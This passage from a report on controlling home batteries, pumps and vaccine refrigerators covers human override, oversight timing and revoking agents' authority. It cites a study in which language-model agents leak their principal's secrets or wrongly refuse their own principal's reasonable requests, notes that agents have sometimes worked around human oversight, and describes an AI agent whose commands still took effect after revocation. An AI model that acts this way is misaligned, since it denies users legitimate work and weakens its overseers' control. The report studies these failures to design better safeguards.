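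For most devices, it makes sense to combine minimums for essential needs, an order of priority for shortages and a formula for dividing whatever is left. The parties have to agree on these rules beforehand. *MPAC* lists three ways to resolve a conflict between agents with different principals: mutual agreement, a policy settled in advance and an agreed arbiter. A battery that must respond within a second can use only the policy, but the parties can use agreement or arbitration to change the policy later.

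### Can a language-model agent be loyal?

Households may eventually have their own agents negotiate with aggregators, but an agent that is helpful to whoever it is talking to would negotiate poorly. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models on conversations in which the agent represents one party and the other side presses it for secrets or concessions. In one example, an agent selling a used car reveals the lowest price the seller would accept. A household's agent would make the same mistake if it told an aggregator the lowest payment the household would take.

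Nine of the models failed in at most about 20 per cent of cases. Three failed in more than half, almost always because they refused reasonable requests from their own principal, and one was in between. On new test cases, the three cautious models leaked secrets in 1 per cent of runs but wrongly refused in 82 per cent. The nine models with low failure rates leaked in 18 per cent and wrongly refused in 9 per cent. Li and Shi tried special instructions and further training, but each reduced one kind of failure and increased the other. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle billing disputes by phone. Newer models may do better than those in the test, which included GPT-5.

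*Loyal Agents* (2026) likewise defines loyalty in terms of information. A loyal agent withholds facts that the other side could exploit and bases its decisions on authorised evidence instead of the other side's claims. This is much narrower than a legal duty of loyalty. An agent could keep a household's information private and still sell the last of the household's stored electricity before a storm. These tests also assume that the agent knows whom it represents, which must be settled first when a battery is shared.

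### What a usable statement must contain

Existing records of delegated authority often omit the beneficiary. Blockchain Commons proposes fields for the party with authority over the work, the agent's claim of delegation, and the scope and limits of that delegation, but no field for who should benefit. The following statement for the home battery could supply that information.

| Item | Example |
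|---|---|
| Beneficiaries, and others it must not harm | The household first, then the aggregator; neighbours on the same wires |
| Quantity to maximise | The household's yearly saving after replacement power, demand charges and wear |
| Minimums | 2.7 kWh in reserve, or 6.75 kWh during a storm warning |
| Order in a shortage | Refrigerator and medical equipment, the rest of the house, exports |
| Division of gains and losses | The household keeps 80 per cent of the net gain, and the aggregator refunds any loss |
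| Use of information | The aggregator may see the charge level but not the lowest payment the household would accept |
| Conflicts | The household's reserve stands until an agreed arbiter decides |
| Proof | A monthly list of exports, prices and replacement costs |
| Changes | The household must agree, and both sides review the terms yearly |

The controller can enforce the minimums and the order of service directly, but the division of gains has to be calculated afterwards. The hardest part is the baseline, which is what the household would have paid if the aggregator had left the battery alone. Nobody can observe that amount, but the parties can agree in advance to estimate it by applying a simple rule, such as "supply the house first and never export from the battery", to the same meter readings. If the aggregator is allowed to choose the baseline afterwards, it can make almost any export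 look profitable for the household.

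## Human override and the time it needs

A device can stay within its limits, serve the right beneficiary and still make a bad choice, such as when a pump keeps irrigating after a pipe has burst. An override lets a person replace the device's choice without ending its authority to act. For example, an owner might stop a battery from selling power because a storm is coming, but still want it to run itself the next day.

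### Approving, supervising and setting rules

In the closest form of oversight, which engineers call having a human in the loop, a person approves each action before the device carries it out. With a human on the loop, the device acts by itself while a person watches and interrupts when necessary. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lists this as one model for AI agents in government, and expects the agents to keep logs that people can review. People can also set rules in advance and let the device run unsupervised.

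Approval takes the most attention. Suppose a water utility has 100 pumps, an AI agent proposes six speed changes a day for each, and an operator needs two minutes to check a proposal properly. The checks would take 20 hours a day, which is full-time work for two and a half operators on eight-hour shifts. A single operator would soon approve most proposals without reading them. Supervision takes less work as long as alarms are rare. Rules need thought only when they are written, but they leave no room for anyone's judgement on the day.

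Most devices need a mixture of automatic action, human supervision and prior approval. A home battery responds to grid frequency by a rule. Its owner can watch the evening export in an app and stop it, but a permanent cut to the storm reserve should wait for the owner's approval.

### Whether a person can act in time

Supervision protects a device only if the person has time to prevent the harm:

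T(harm) > T(detection) + T(notification) + T(decision) + T(execution)

T(harm) is the time from the start of the fault to the last moment when stopping it still helps. The other terms are the times it takes to notice the fault, tell someone, let them decide and carry out the decision.

Suppose a pump is damaged after three minutes without water. An alert reaches the operator 30 seconds after the water runs out, and the operator takes four minutes to decide and stop the pump. The pump therefore stops after four and a half minutes, 90 seconds too late. Even an instant alert would not prevent the damage, because the operator's response takes longer than three minutes.

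An automatic trip solves the problem. If the controller detects a fall in motor current, waits ten seconds in case an air bubble caused it, and then cuts the power, the pump stops with 170 seconds to spare. The operator then decides whether to restart it. If the tank holds a day's water, the operator has hours to find out why the well ran dry.

A full cold store leaves much more time. The 20-tonne frozen load in the first section takes about 16 hours to warm by three degrees on average, but its outer boxes warm faster. The alarm waits 30 minutes to rule out an open door, the message takes five minutes, the engineer on call needs 15 minutes to decide, and driving there and connecting a generator takes two hours. The total is 2 hours 50 minutes, so if the outer boxes warm by three degrees in four hours, there is over an hour to spare.

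A vaccine refrigerator can give staff enough time to intervene during the day but not at night. If its compressor fails at 5 °C and the air warms by 0.1 °C a minute, it reaches the 8 °C limit in 30 minutes. An alarm set at 7 °C sounds after 20 minutes, leaving ten. That is enough for a nurse in the next room to move the vaccine to a cool box, but not for a nurse at home 40 minutes away. An alarm that detects the stopped compressor directly could sound almost 20 minutes earlier, but the nurse at home would still arrive too late.

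| Situation | Time available | Time a person needs | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, sudden fall in frequency | 1 second | 18 seconds in EDF Energy's scenario, from the fault to the first battery acting on an instruction | Rule set in advance |
| Pump without water | 3 minutes | 4.5 minutes | Automatic trip, then a person decides on the restart |
| Vaccine refrigerator, failed compressor | 30 minutes | 25 minutes with a nurse on site, 60 or more at night | Supervision by day, backup cooling at night |
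| Frozen store, failed compressor | 4 hours | 2 hours 50 minutes | Supervision |

Average response times can be misleading. If an operator stops a dry pump in one minute on nine occasions out of ten but takes ten minutes on the tenth, the average is 1.9 minutes. Adding the 30-second alert gives 2.4 minutes, which seems fast enough to prevent damage, yet one dry pump in ten is damaged. Designers should plan for a slow response, such as the slowest in 100, and allow for several alarms at once, because one operator may have to deal with 20 pumps after a power cut.

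### The December 2025 guidance

On 3 December 2025, CISA and its partners in Australia and five other countries published guidance on AI in industrial control. It starts from the position that "humans are responsible for functional safety" and asks for people to take part in critical decisions. When AI only makes recommendations, operators can put them through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. The agencies urge more caution when AI controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators know about it. If AI is changing the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the equipment's state to determine when a person steps in.

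CISA wants every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. Operators should set the thresholds for switching beforehand, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Buyers should ask vendors whether a product works without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud, and should keep the power to disable its AI features.

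The guidance is voluntary and gives no response times. It recommends keeping a human in the loop partly because AI may be too slow for some processes, but a person is usually slower. A pump running dry would be damaged if it had to wait for approval before stopping.

The advice is workable if conventional automation handles anything that needs a response within seconds and people approve the AI's plans for the hours ahead, such as tomorrow's battery schedule or a new temperature setting for a cold store.

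A learned controller that adjusts a pump's speed every few seconds to hold the water pressure is harder to oversee, because nobody can approve each adjustment. The utility can set a pressure band and have a fixed rule take over whenever the pressure leaves it, but the handover also takes time, which engineers have to include in the test. Households have no control room, so for a home battery the aggregator would have to do most of the oversight.

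In May 2026 the agencies then published more general advice on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to Cybersecurity Dive, it recommends human approval for actions "where the cost of error is high", such as system resets or the deletion of critical records. For physical devices, the time available to act matters as much as the harm an error could do. A person should approve raising a vaccine refrigerator's temperature limit, because the change is risky and can wait. But stopping a pump that is running dry can't wait for approval, even if the pump is expensive.

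### Forms of override

| Form | Who should hold it | How long it lasts | How control returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical switch | Anyone at the device | Until someone resets it | A person checks the device and restarts it on the spot |
| Local setting | The owner, and users the owner chooses | A few hours, or until the next scheduled change | Automatically, after a notice |
| Remote command | The operator, and the network operator within its limits | A stated period, such as two hours | Automatically when the period ends |
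| Automatic trip | Nobody on the day, since the maker or a safety engineer sets it beforehand | Until the cause has gone | Automatically after a harmless cause, otherwise by a person |

A physical switch is the most dependable override because it needs no password or internet connection. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends that people review, approve and monitor what AI agents do, but agents have sometimes weakened or worked around human oversight. A stop switch should therefore cut the motor's power directly, not send the agent a request to stop.

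Stopping a device is not always safe, however. Cutting the power to a vaccine refrigerator spoils the vaccine, so the refrigerator also needs a bypass switch that puts the compressor under an ordinary thermostat. If a technician has switched off a pump to work on it, no remote command or automatic restart should be able to start it.

Local settings and remote commands need an end time. In *Beyond Automation*, Bourg, Godinez and colleagues tested remote control of thermostats in 63 Californian homes between 2023 and 2025. One of the two brands had a permanent hold, which keeps the temperature constant and makes the thermostat reject control signals. The researchers think this may explain why that brand generally rejected more signals. A household that presses "hold" on one uncomfortable evening could drop out of the programme for months without meaning to. If the hold expired after a few hours,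 the household could still leave the programme, but only deliberately.

When control returns, the controller should start from the device's present state. If an owner has stopped a battery from exporting for two hours, the battery shouldn't make up the missed sales by discharging at full power. A pump that tripped because the well was dry might restart by itself after the well has had time to refill, but after three trips in a day it should wait for a person.

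Nobody should be able to override, on site or remotely, a limit that protects other people. These limits include a battery's cut-offs for cell temperature and voltage, which help prevent fires, and the pressure relief valve on a pump. A nurse should be able to make a vaccine refrigerator cool sooner, but not set it to 12 °C or below freezing. When a limit protects only the owner's equipment, the owner should usually have the final say. A farmer whose barn is on fire may reasonably choose to ruin a pump by running it past its overheating limit. The maker can have the pump record the override in case the farmer later makes a warranty claim.

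### How often people override thermostats

Much of the field evidence on household overrides comes from thermostats that electricity companies adjust remotely. On a hot afternoon, the company raises the temperature setting in thousands of homes by a few degrees so that air conditioners use less power. Customers can usually change the setting back. This evidence is about how people react to remote control and doesn't cover how AI behaves.

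*Peak Perks Program Evaluation Report* (Huston, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an Ontario thermostat programme with about 139,000 participants. In nine three-hour events in summer 2024, between 14 and 33 per cent of participants overrode the adjustment to their thermostats. To measure the effect on electricity demand, the evaluators randomly divided a smaller group of participants in two, adjusted the thermostats of one half, and compared the two halves' meter readings. Between 18 and 26 per cent of the households with adjusted thermostats overrode the change, yet demand fell by an average of 0.59 kW per thermostat, or 32 per cent.

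Overrides in Ontario were more common on hotter days, when the grid is most likely to be strained. In California, Bourg and colleagues found that the override rate stayed steady as the temperature rose. The Ontario result comes from far more homes but only nine events. The Ontario programme's operator and its contractor define an override differently, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Older figures are similar. Bourg and colleagues cite a rate of 14.8 per cent for California in 2019, and *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) cites a 2017 estimate of up to 30 per cent. Some published rates are probably too low for ordinary households, because utilities remove customers who override often.

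Too many notices can lead people to override a device. In one Californian test, the thermostats received a new setting every hour, and participants got up to seven notices in a single control period. No thermostat completed all the signals on any day of the test. Bourg and colleagues attribute this to notification fatigue and general dissatisfaction. People need notice to supervise a device, but one message with a start time, an end time and a cancel button would probably work better than seven separate ones.

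An override doesn't always mean that someone objects to the programme. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency* (2026), a study of a voluntary request to save energy in Michigan, found that households tend to override their usual thermostat settings in extreme cold whether or not there is an emergency.

Operators can plan for overrides. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* examined about 5,000 US households and found that temperature, housing type, earlier overrides and exposure to earlier demand flexibility events help to predict them. If a fraction p of homes will override and contribute nothing, an operator needs 1/(1 − p) times as many homes as it would if none did. For example, if a third of homes override, it needs 50% more homes.

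Sacramento's utility also staggers the start times. *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* (Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty) describes the programme, which had about 28,000 participants in 2025, all able to override at any time. Savings normally fall after the first hour, as some customers override and air conditioners restart in homes that have warmed up. Starting some homes later replaces part of the lost savings, and total savings became steadier from year to year.

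### Opting out in an emergency

On 30 August 2022, after a 750 MW coal-fired unit failed during a heatwave, Xcel Energy raised the thermostat settings of 22,000 customers in Colorado and prevented them from changing the settings back. CPR News (2022) reported that the company had adjusted thermostats 35 times in six years and had always given customers a chance to override the change first. This time it gave no notice because, it said, the unit had failed too quickly. One customer, Tony Talarico, said his thermostat was locked at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C).

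The programme's rules allowed customers to override ordinary adjustments but let Xcel lock their thermostats in an "energy emergency", according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022). An Xcel vice-president told ABC 10 News San Diego that customers had joined voluntarily, for a $100 credit and $25 a year, and had agreed to give up some control. Talarico, one of the customers, said he had no idea he could be locked out. The programme's public website referred to managing demand on the hottest days but didn't mention equipment failures.

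Ontario's figures allow a rough estimate of how much more power a lockout saves. At 0.59 kW each, 22,000 homes would save 13 MW with overrides allowed. If 22 per cent of them overrode and saved nothing, a lockout would raise the total to about 16.6 MW. The extra 3.6 MW is about 0.5 per cent of the failed unit's capacity. Colorado's homes and Xcel's adjustment may have differed from Ontario's, but the gain was probably small.

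A small gain can still matter if the grid is very close to failing. The alternative may be to cut power to whole districts, including to people who depend on medical equipment and never joined any programme. An absolute right to opt out would put one household's comfort ahead of those people's power supply.

But lockouts can reduce participation. Utility Dive reports a survey in which 29 per cent of would-be participants worried about someone else controlling their thermostat. One of the two companies behind the survey, Resideo, sells thermostats. In the Colorado estimate, if a lockout led more than 22 per cent of participants to leave, the next lockout would save less than an ordinary event with everyone still enrolled.

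A higher price is a milder way to discourage overrides. Some Sacramento customers pay an extra 50 cents per kilowatt-hour during events and 2 cents less at most other times in summer. Running a 3 kW air conditioner for two hours during an event costs them $3 more, so they can still override if they need to. Liddell and colleagues found that these customers saved more electricity than others, but the utility had mostly recruited people who were likely to gain from the tariff, so the price may not explain the difference. The charge is also harder on poor households that need cooling for health reasons.

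A utility can also ask customers to adjust their own thermostats. On 7 August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) encouraged its Colorado customers to set theirs to 78 °F or higher between 3 pm and 10 pm. Such a request reaches far more than 22,000 homes, but the utility can't know in advance how many will comply.

Owners should always be able to opt out when an aggregator or utility is only trying to save or earn money. In a declared emergency, a lockout is reasonable if the customer has agreed to it separately, it has a maximum temperature and a time limit, and people at medical risk are exempt. The customer should also be able to switch the equipment off. An irrigation pump can usually wait a few hours, so it is a better candidate for a lockout than an air conditioner. Vaccine refrigerators and battery reserves that run medical equipment should never be subject to a lockout.

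### Losing skill and trusting too much

An operator can have plenty of time and still fail to act, because the alarm seems false or because nobody remembers how to run the equipment by hand. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can cause further mistakes, and that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills people need when the AI fails.

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose a pump runs dry on one day in 1,000, and the detector catches 99 per cent of these faults but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal days. The probability that an alarm is genuine is

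(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

With 100 pumps, the operator gets about one false alarm a day and one genuine alarm every ten days. An operator who has dismissed ten false alarms will probably check the next alarm more slowly, so the four minutes in the time test may become eight.

Trusting the controller too much causes the opposite mistake. An operator who has approved hundreds of sensible proposals may stop reading them, and will then miss whatever the AI misses. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output by other means, such as a separate vibration or temperature sensor or their own senses. An operator could confirm that a pump is moving water by reading the flow meter or listening to the pump, instead of asking the agent that controls it.

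When hackers attacked water systems in several US states in July 2026, some utilities took their systems offline and switched to manual operation, Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*. Hackers targeted more than 100 systems that month and changed passwords on some of them, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. An operator whose password no longer works can't send a remote command, but can still go to the pump and use the switch.

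Few operators could run their equipment manually for long. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security...*, cites a survey in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The figure comes from a report by an industry coalition that campaigns for stronger security, but a simple example shows the staffing problem. If 100 pumps each need two half-hour visits a day, manual operation takes 100 hours a day, or more than 12 people on eight-hour shifts. A utility that cut its staff after automating the pumps may not have that many people.

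Regular practice can preserve the skills, but it can't replace the missing staff. A utility could have its operators take turns running a pump by hand each month, and it could time their responses to unannounced test alarms. If they take seven minutes instead of the four the designers assumed, the designers should use seven in the time test and reconsider which faults need an automatic trip.

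## Withdrawing authority, including from a device that is offline

Revocation withdraws authority, whereas an override leaves it in place. A farmer may revoke a contractor's access to a pump when the contract ends, and a household may revoke an aggregator's access to its battery when it moves house. This can take seconds if the device is online, but an offline device may go on acting for days because it has not received the revocation.

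### From the decision to the closed valve

Suppose a contractor's software opens an irrigation valve at noon and starts the pump for a six-hour run at 25 cubic metres an hour. At 14:00 the farmer ends the contract and invalidates the contractor's credential. The controller checks that credential only at noon, when it accepts the command, and the motorised valve stays open until its motor closes it. The water keeps flowing until 18:00, so the field gets another 100 cubic metres after the contract ends.

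Stopping the water earlier takes six steps:

| Step | On the farm | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | The farmer ends the contractor's authority | Someone else may have forged the order |
| Notify | The farmer's software tells the pump | The message may not arrive |
| Invalidate credentials | The pump rejects new commands from the contractor | The noon run continues |
| Stop work in progress | The controller cancels the run and any later runs it has stored | The valve is still open |
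| Reach a safe physical state | The pump slows down and the valve closes | The valve may jam |
| Confirm | The flow meter reads zero | The meter may have failed |

To reach a safe state, the controller should slow the pump and close the valve gradually. If a valve instantly stops water moving at 1.5 metres a second through a long steel pipe, the pressure jumps by about 15 bar, which is more than many irrigation systems can take. The farmer needs a measurement to confirm the result, because the controller's own report may be wrong, as with the television plug in Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez's simulated house.

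Authority may need to be revoked even when there is no dispute. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists reasons to revoke an AI agent's authority, including a finished task, a leaked credential, an unusual pattern of requests, and a change to the agent's prompt or model. A change of model is easy to overlook. If a farmer approves an agent in spring to run a pump, a summer update may replace its model. The paper also distinguishes between registered, active, suspended and retired agents. Suspension is easy to reverse, so it makes sense when the farmer only suspects a problem. Retiring an agent instead of deleting it preserves the record of what it did.

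The order of the steps matters too. *Nexus* (2026), which describes software for running AI agents across servers and devices, reports 12 trials in which researchers queued a command for an Android device. In six trials, the device had a valid login token and carried out the command within about ten seconds. In the other six, the researchers had replaced the token on the server while the device still held the old one. The device did not carry out the command, and it stopped contacting the server for new commands until the researchers paired it again.

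That command could have been an order to stop. A farmer who wants to shut down a pump should therefore send the stop order first, check that the water has stopped, and only then invalidate the credential the pump uses to log in. But if a thief has the contractor's credential, the farmer should invalidate it at once.

A notice can also arrive and have no effect. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a network in which eight gateways checked commands before they could change files or databases. Two servers received each revocation, and each server passed it to four of the gateways. The researchers then blocked the link between one server and its gateways. That server still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so it looked successful to the sender. Of 225 later commands, only the 112 handled by the cut-off gateways took effect. Once the link was restored,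 no commands did.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with an AI agent that chose its own commands. The gateways rejected all 31 of its later commands when the link was working, but 145 of 344 changed something when the link was blocked. They conclude that a revocation is complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it enforces the change and independent checks find no further effects during a set period. A farm where one gateway box serves several pumps can have the same weakness, because the box may store the revocation while its radio link to the farthest pump is down.

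In another case, the right computer received the revocation but did not apply it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a laboratory system that automatically disconnects suspicious devices from a network. Its login server downloaded each new list of revoked certificates but kept using the old list in its memory until it restarted, so a revoked device could still log in. Reloading the server's settings did not fix this.

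### Work that has already started

Zhou and Zhang point out that the effect of revocation depends on how far the work has progressed. A household can cancel a battery export before it starts or stop it halfway, but it cannot get back energy that has already left or recall meter readings that the aggregator has copied.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) defines the revocation of a grant as finished when nothing new can take effect under that grant and the records account for everything that took effect before the block. The paper calls this state root-scoped authorization quiescence, where the root is the original grant from which later permissions derive.

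Withdrawing authority takes both a cut and a fence. The cut ends the grant at its source, so that nobody can obtain new permissions under it. The fence is a check at the point where an action takes effect, and it rejects anything that relies on the ended grant. If a farmer withdraws a contractor's authority to run a pump, the farmer's software makes the cut, and the pump's controller needs the fence. Without the fence, a start time that the contractor stored last week would still start the pump.

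Zhu and Wang tested this in 17 cases, all of which gave the results they expected. The main comparison used an action that a program had already scheduled when they tried to stop it.

| Intervention | Cases | Did the scheduled action take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| The program acknowledged a cancellation | 2 | Yes |
| Cut only | 1 | Yes |
| Cut and fence | 2 | No |
| Cut and fence, then a restart | 1 | No |
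| Cut and fence, with a program that had loaded its data before the cut | 1 | No |

The tests ran locally, with harmless records in place of real actions. They support the logic of the method, but they don't measure how well it would work on a network of pumps.

The method gives one of three verdicts: quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate. A device that nobody can reach or check is indeterminate, and waiting longer does not change that. Zhu and Wang prove that an outside observer cannot reliably tell whether such a device has a stored action. An app for managing pumps should likewise show "not confirmed" when an owner revokes access to an offline pump.

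Their definition of quiescence expressly excludes physical effects. An action the controller accepted before the fence may run to its end, so the contractor's grant could count as quiescent while water from the noon run was still flowing. A controller could solve this by dividing a long run into short periods and checking the grant at the start of each. With five-minute periods, a six-hour run would need 72 checks, and a revocation that reached the controller would stop the pump within five minutes.

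### How long a disconnected device keeps its authority

When a device is offline, the only limits on its authority are those it already holds, such as an expiry date. Suppose a credential lasts for a time L and the device renews it every r. When the link fails, the last renewal took place at most r ago, so the time remaining is

L − r ≤ remaining time ≤ L

If each authorisation lasts 24 hours (L) and the device renews it every hour (r), the device can work through any outage of up to 23 hours. But if it loses contact just after renewing, and the owner then revokes its authority, it may keep acting for another 24 hours. Renewing every ten minutes would extend the outage it can always work through to 23 hours and 50 minutes, but it could still act for up to 24 hours after revocation.

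A connected device can also keep its authority for up to 24 hours if the issuer refuses to renew the credential but does not revoke it. The device should therefore treat a refusal as a revocation, which reduces the delay to at most one hour. It must distinguish a signed refusal from a failed connection, or it would stop every time the link dropped.

To choose L, the owner needs to know the longest outage the device must work through, D, and the longest time a revoked device may keep acting, W. The credential must last at least D + r and at most W, so a suitable lifetime exists only if

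D + r ≤ W

Suppose a vaccine container can be out of contact at sea for 21 days, and the health ministry wants a dismissed shipping line to lose control within two. No single credential lifetime can cover 21 days offline and also meet the two-day limit, so the permissions need to be treated separately. Permission to change the temperature can expire after two days, while the container keeps cooling to 5 °C without needing a credential.

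*Towards security recommendations for public-key infrastructures for production environments* (2021), a paper about factory equipment, also recommends strict limits on certificate lifetimes for devices cut off from public networks. It adds that technicians can deliver lists of revoked certificates along with firmware updates. This would help with a pump serviced every month, but it is far too slow when a credential has been stolen.

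A credential with only a time limit may allow too many actions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, points out that software agents can do a great deal before a credential expires, and suggests limiting the number of operations as well. It describes revoking tokens that one agent has passed to another offline as "largely unsolved".

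For a battery, the equivalent is a limit on energy. A full 13.5 kWh battery with a reserve of 2.7 kWh can discharge 10.8 kWh, which takes about two hours and ten minutes at 5 kW. If it recharged at the same rate, it could discharge six times in 24 hours, for a total of 65 kWh. A grant that allowed only 10.8 kWh between renewals would stop the battery after the first discharge. The disadvantage is that the limit would also apply to an aggregator with a valid grant during an outage.

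Expiry also depends on the device's clock. A cheap quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million is wrong by less than two seconds a day, which hardly matters. A clock that resets to its factory date after a power cut is much worse, because it can make an expired credential valid again. The controller should store the latest time it has recorded and reject any earlier time.

### Short credentials, revocation lists and regular signals

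A credential can instead last for years, and its issuer can withdraw it by adding it to a revocation list. The device then has to check the list, which can be very long. *Communication-efficient Certificate Revocation Management for Advanced Metering Infrastructure and IoT* (2019), a paper about smart meters, cites a chip flaw that led to the revocation of more than 700,000 certificates. At 20 bytes for each serial number, a list of them would take up 14 megabytes, far more memory than a cheap microcontroller has.

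*Atlas* (2026), a proposal for letting devices from different manufacturers authenticate one another, sends gateways compressed lists instead. A simple compressed list needs about ten bits per certificate, or less than 900 kilobytes in this example. It would wrongly flag about one in 100 valid certificates as revoked, so the gateway would need a further check to avoid locking out legitimate devices.

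A report on home energy equipment by Sandia (2019), a US national laboratory, describes two options for a device that cannot get the latest list of revoked credentials. It can reject every credential it cannot check, which makes it unusable whenever the link fails. Or it can accept them all, which lets a contractor whose credential has been revoked keep using it by blocking the link. An irrigation pump could use both rules, requiring a current list before it starts but accepting an order to stop without one.

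With regular "still authorised" signals, a device may continue only as long as the signals keep arriving. If they come every five minutes and a pump stops after 15 minutes without one, it will stop 10 to 15 minutes after being disconnected. A credential that lasts 15 minutes and renews every five gives the same delay. Unlike a credential, one signed message can serve a thousand devices, provided it names any that have lost their authority. But devices that depend on the same signal also stop together if it fails, as a later section discusses.

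| Method | Longest delay if the revoked device is online | Longest delay if it is offline | What happens to a valid device in an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour credential, renewed hourly | 1 hour, if a refusal ends its authority | 24 hours | It stops after 23 to 24 hours |
| Revocation list, fetched daily | 1 day | Until the credential expires, which may be years | It continues or stops, depending on its rule for missing lists |
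| Signal every 5 minutes with a 15-minute limit | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | It stops after 10 to 15 minutes |

For most batteries and pumps, a credential that lasts about a day, combined with an immediate notice of revocation, seems best. Connected devices lose their authority when they receive the notice, and offline devices lose it when the credential expires. Requiring a signal every few minutes makes sense only if the link is very reliable or an unnecessary stop does little harm.

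An offline pump has no current list to check credentials against, so a dismissed contractor's credential may still look valid. *PKI Scalability Issues* describes short proofs of validity that a user can carry on a smart card, each lasting perhaps a day. While employed, the contractor could use a phone to fetch the day's proof in town and then show it to the pump. Once the farmer stopped issuing these proofs to the contractor, the pump would reject the contractor from the next day, even if it had been offline for a month.

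Home batteries that use IEEE 2030.5, the messaging standard described earlier, have certificates that never expire. According to Sandia, the standard also forbids revocation lists and online status checks. The utility instead withdraws authority by removing the battery from its list of authorised devices. SunSpec Alliance's *SecureG & SunSpec Present 2030.5 PKI Rollout Updates* (2024) also describes such lists as the way to deal with compromised equipment.

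Under this approach, a utility deals only with batteries it has enrolled, so it does not need a worldwide list, and it can block a battery the next time the battery connects. But because each utility keeps its own list, a thief whose stolen certificate no longer works with one utility may be able to use it with another. Sandia also warns that if a manufacturer with the power to issue certificates breaks the rules, nobody can effectively stop it from issuing more.

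According to the Common Smart Inverter Profile Working Group, an aggregator that no longer manages a battery asks the utility to delete the battery's record, or deletes it itself if the utility's server allows this. The household has no direct part in this process, so a household that leaves a virtual power plant should ask for written confirmation that the aggregator has requested or made the deletion.

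### When someone has more than one grant

Suppose two farms jointly own a pump, and each may authorise other people to run it. Each has authorised the same contractor, who has given a monitoring company weekend access. Farm A then withdraws its authorisation. If the pump's software cut off both the contractor and the monitoring company, it would also cancel permissions that Farm B still wants them to have.

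Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat this as a problem about a network. Each party is a point, and each grant is an arrow from the party that gives it to the party that receives it. The owners are the roots. A party has authority if an unbroken chain of arrows leads to it from a root. If G is the network and e is the grant that someone withdraws, the parties that lose authority are

T = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

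where reach(G) is the set of parties that the roots can reach, and the backslash means "without". In other words, T contains the parties that an owner could reach before the withdrawal but not after it.

| Grant withdrawn | Who loses authority |
|---|---|
| Farm A's grant to the contractor | Nobody |
| Farm B's grant to the contractor | Nobody |
| Both farms' grants | The contractor and the monitoring company |
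| The contractor's grant to the monitoring company | The monitoring company |

When both farms withdraw their grants at once, the software has to remove both arrows before it recalculates. If it calculated each withdrawal separately and combined the results, it would wrongly show that nobody had lost authority. In tests on random networks, this shortcut missed at least one party that had lost authority in about 21 per cent of cases.

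VERA also tested the usual alternatives on 1,960 withdrawals from workflows in which AI agents delegated tasks to one another. Cutting off everyone further down the chain gave the correct result in only 36 per cent of cases. This method wrongly cut off the agent in all 320 cases where it had lost one grant but still had another valid one. Looking only at the agents registered with one organisation was correct in 49 per cent of cases, and typically failed by leaving access in place. For example, the farm's software might cut off the contractor but miss the monitoring company, whose account is with another provider. The researchers designed the workflows, so the percentages do not show how often such mistakes happen in practice.

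Revocations also need protection against forgery, since a forged one could cut off a farm's water. In VERA, only the party that made a grant can withdraw it, and the software rejected all 500 test revocations that someone else had signed.

The formula applies when either grant alone is enough. If a vaccine container's temperature can change only with the approval of both the shipping line and the health ministry, withdrawing either approval ends the permission. The software also has to calculate each permission separately. If Farm A allowed the contractor 200 cubic metres a day and Farm B allows 80, the contractor keeps access after Farm A withdraws but may pump only 80.

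Zhu and Wang would allow a run started under Farm A's grant to continue only if the system moved it to Farm B's grant, checked that this grant permitted it, and recorded the change. Without these steps, the contractor could use Farm B's grant to justify a run that only Farm A had approved.

The formula also covers only the withdrawals that the pump's software has received. Liu and colleagues suggest planning for the delay. A party that gives v commands an hour, with a credential that lasts L hours and news that takes d hours to arrive, could give up to

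v × (L + d)

commands after the owner's decision. For a contractor's software that sends six commands an hour, with a 24-hour credential and a 15-minute delay, that is about 145 commands.

### What the device does without instructions

A device still needs a default state when its authority to follow someone's instructions ends. Continuing with the last instruction is the easiest default to program, but it is often a poor one after a revocation because the instruction came from the revoked party. A battery that kept following a dismissed aggregator's schedule might keep selling the household's power every evening.

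| Device and job | Sensible default | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Home battery | Stop exporting, but continue to supply the house | A missed sale costs little, and unwanted exports can overload local wires |
| Vaccine refrigerator | Keep the air between 2 and 8 °C | Stopping would spoil the vaccine |
| Pump that keeps a cellar dry | Run whenever the water reaches a set level | Stopping would flood the cellar |
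| Pump that fills a drinking-water tank | Fill the tank, then stop | People need water, but an overflow wastes it |
| Irrigation pump | Stop | Crops can usually wait a day, and a burst pipe could drain the well |

The same model of pump can do all three jobs, so the manufacturer cannot choose one safe default for every customer. The installer has to set the default, and someone has to change it if the pump moves from a cellar to a field. Even the irrigation default has exceptions, since a pump that sprays an orchard to protect it from frost should keep running through the night.

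The device's limits must still apply in the default state. The cellar pump should still stop if it runs dry, and the refrigerator must not freeze the vaccine. The default state should also not require a credential that can expire, because a refrigerator that had been offline for too long would then lose its permission to cool.

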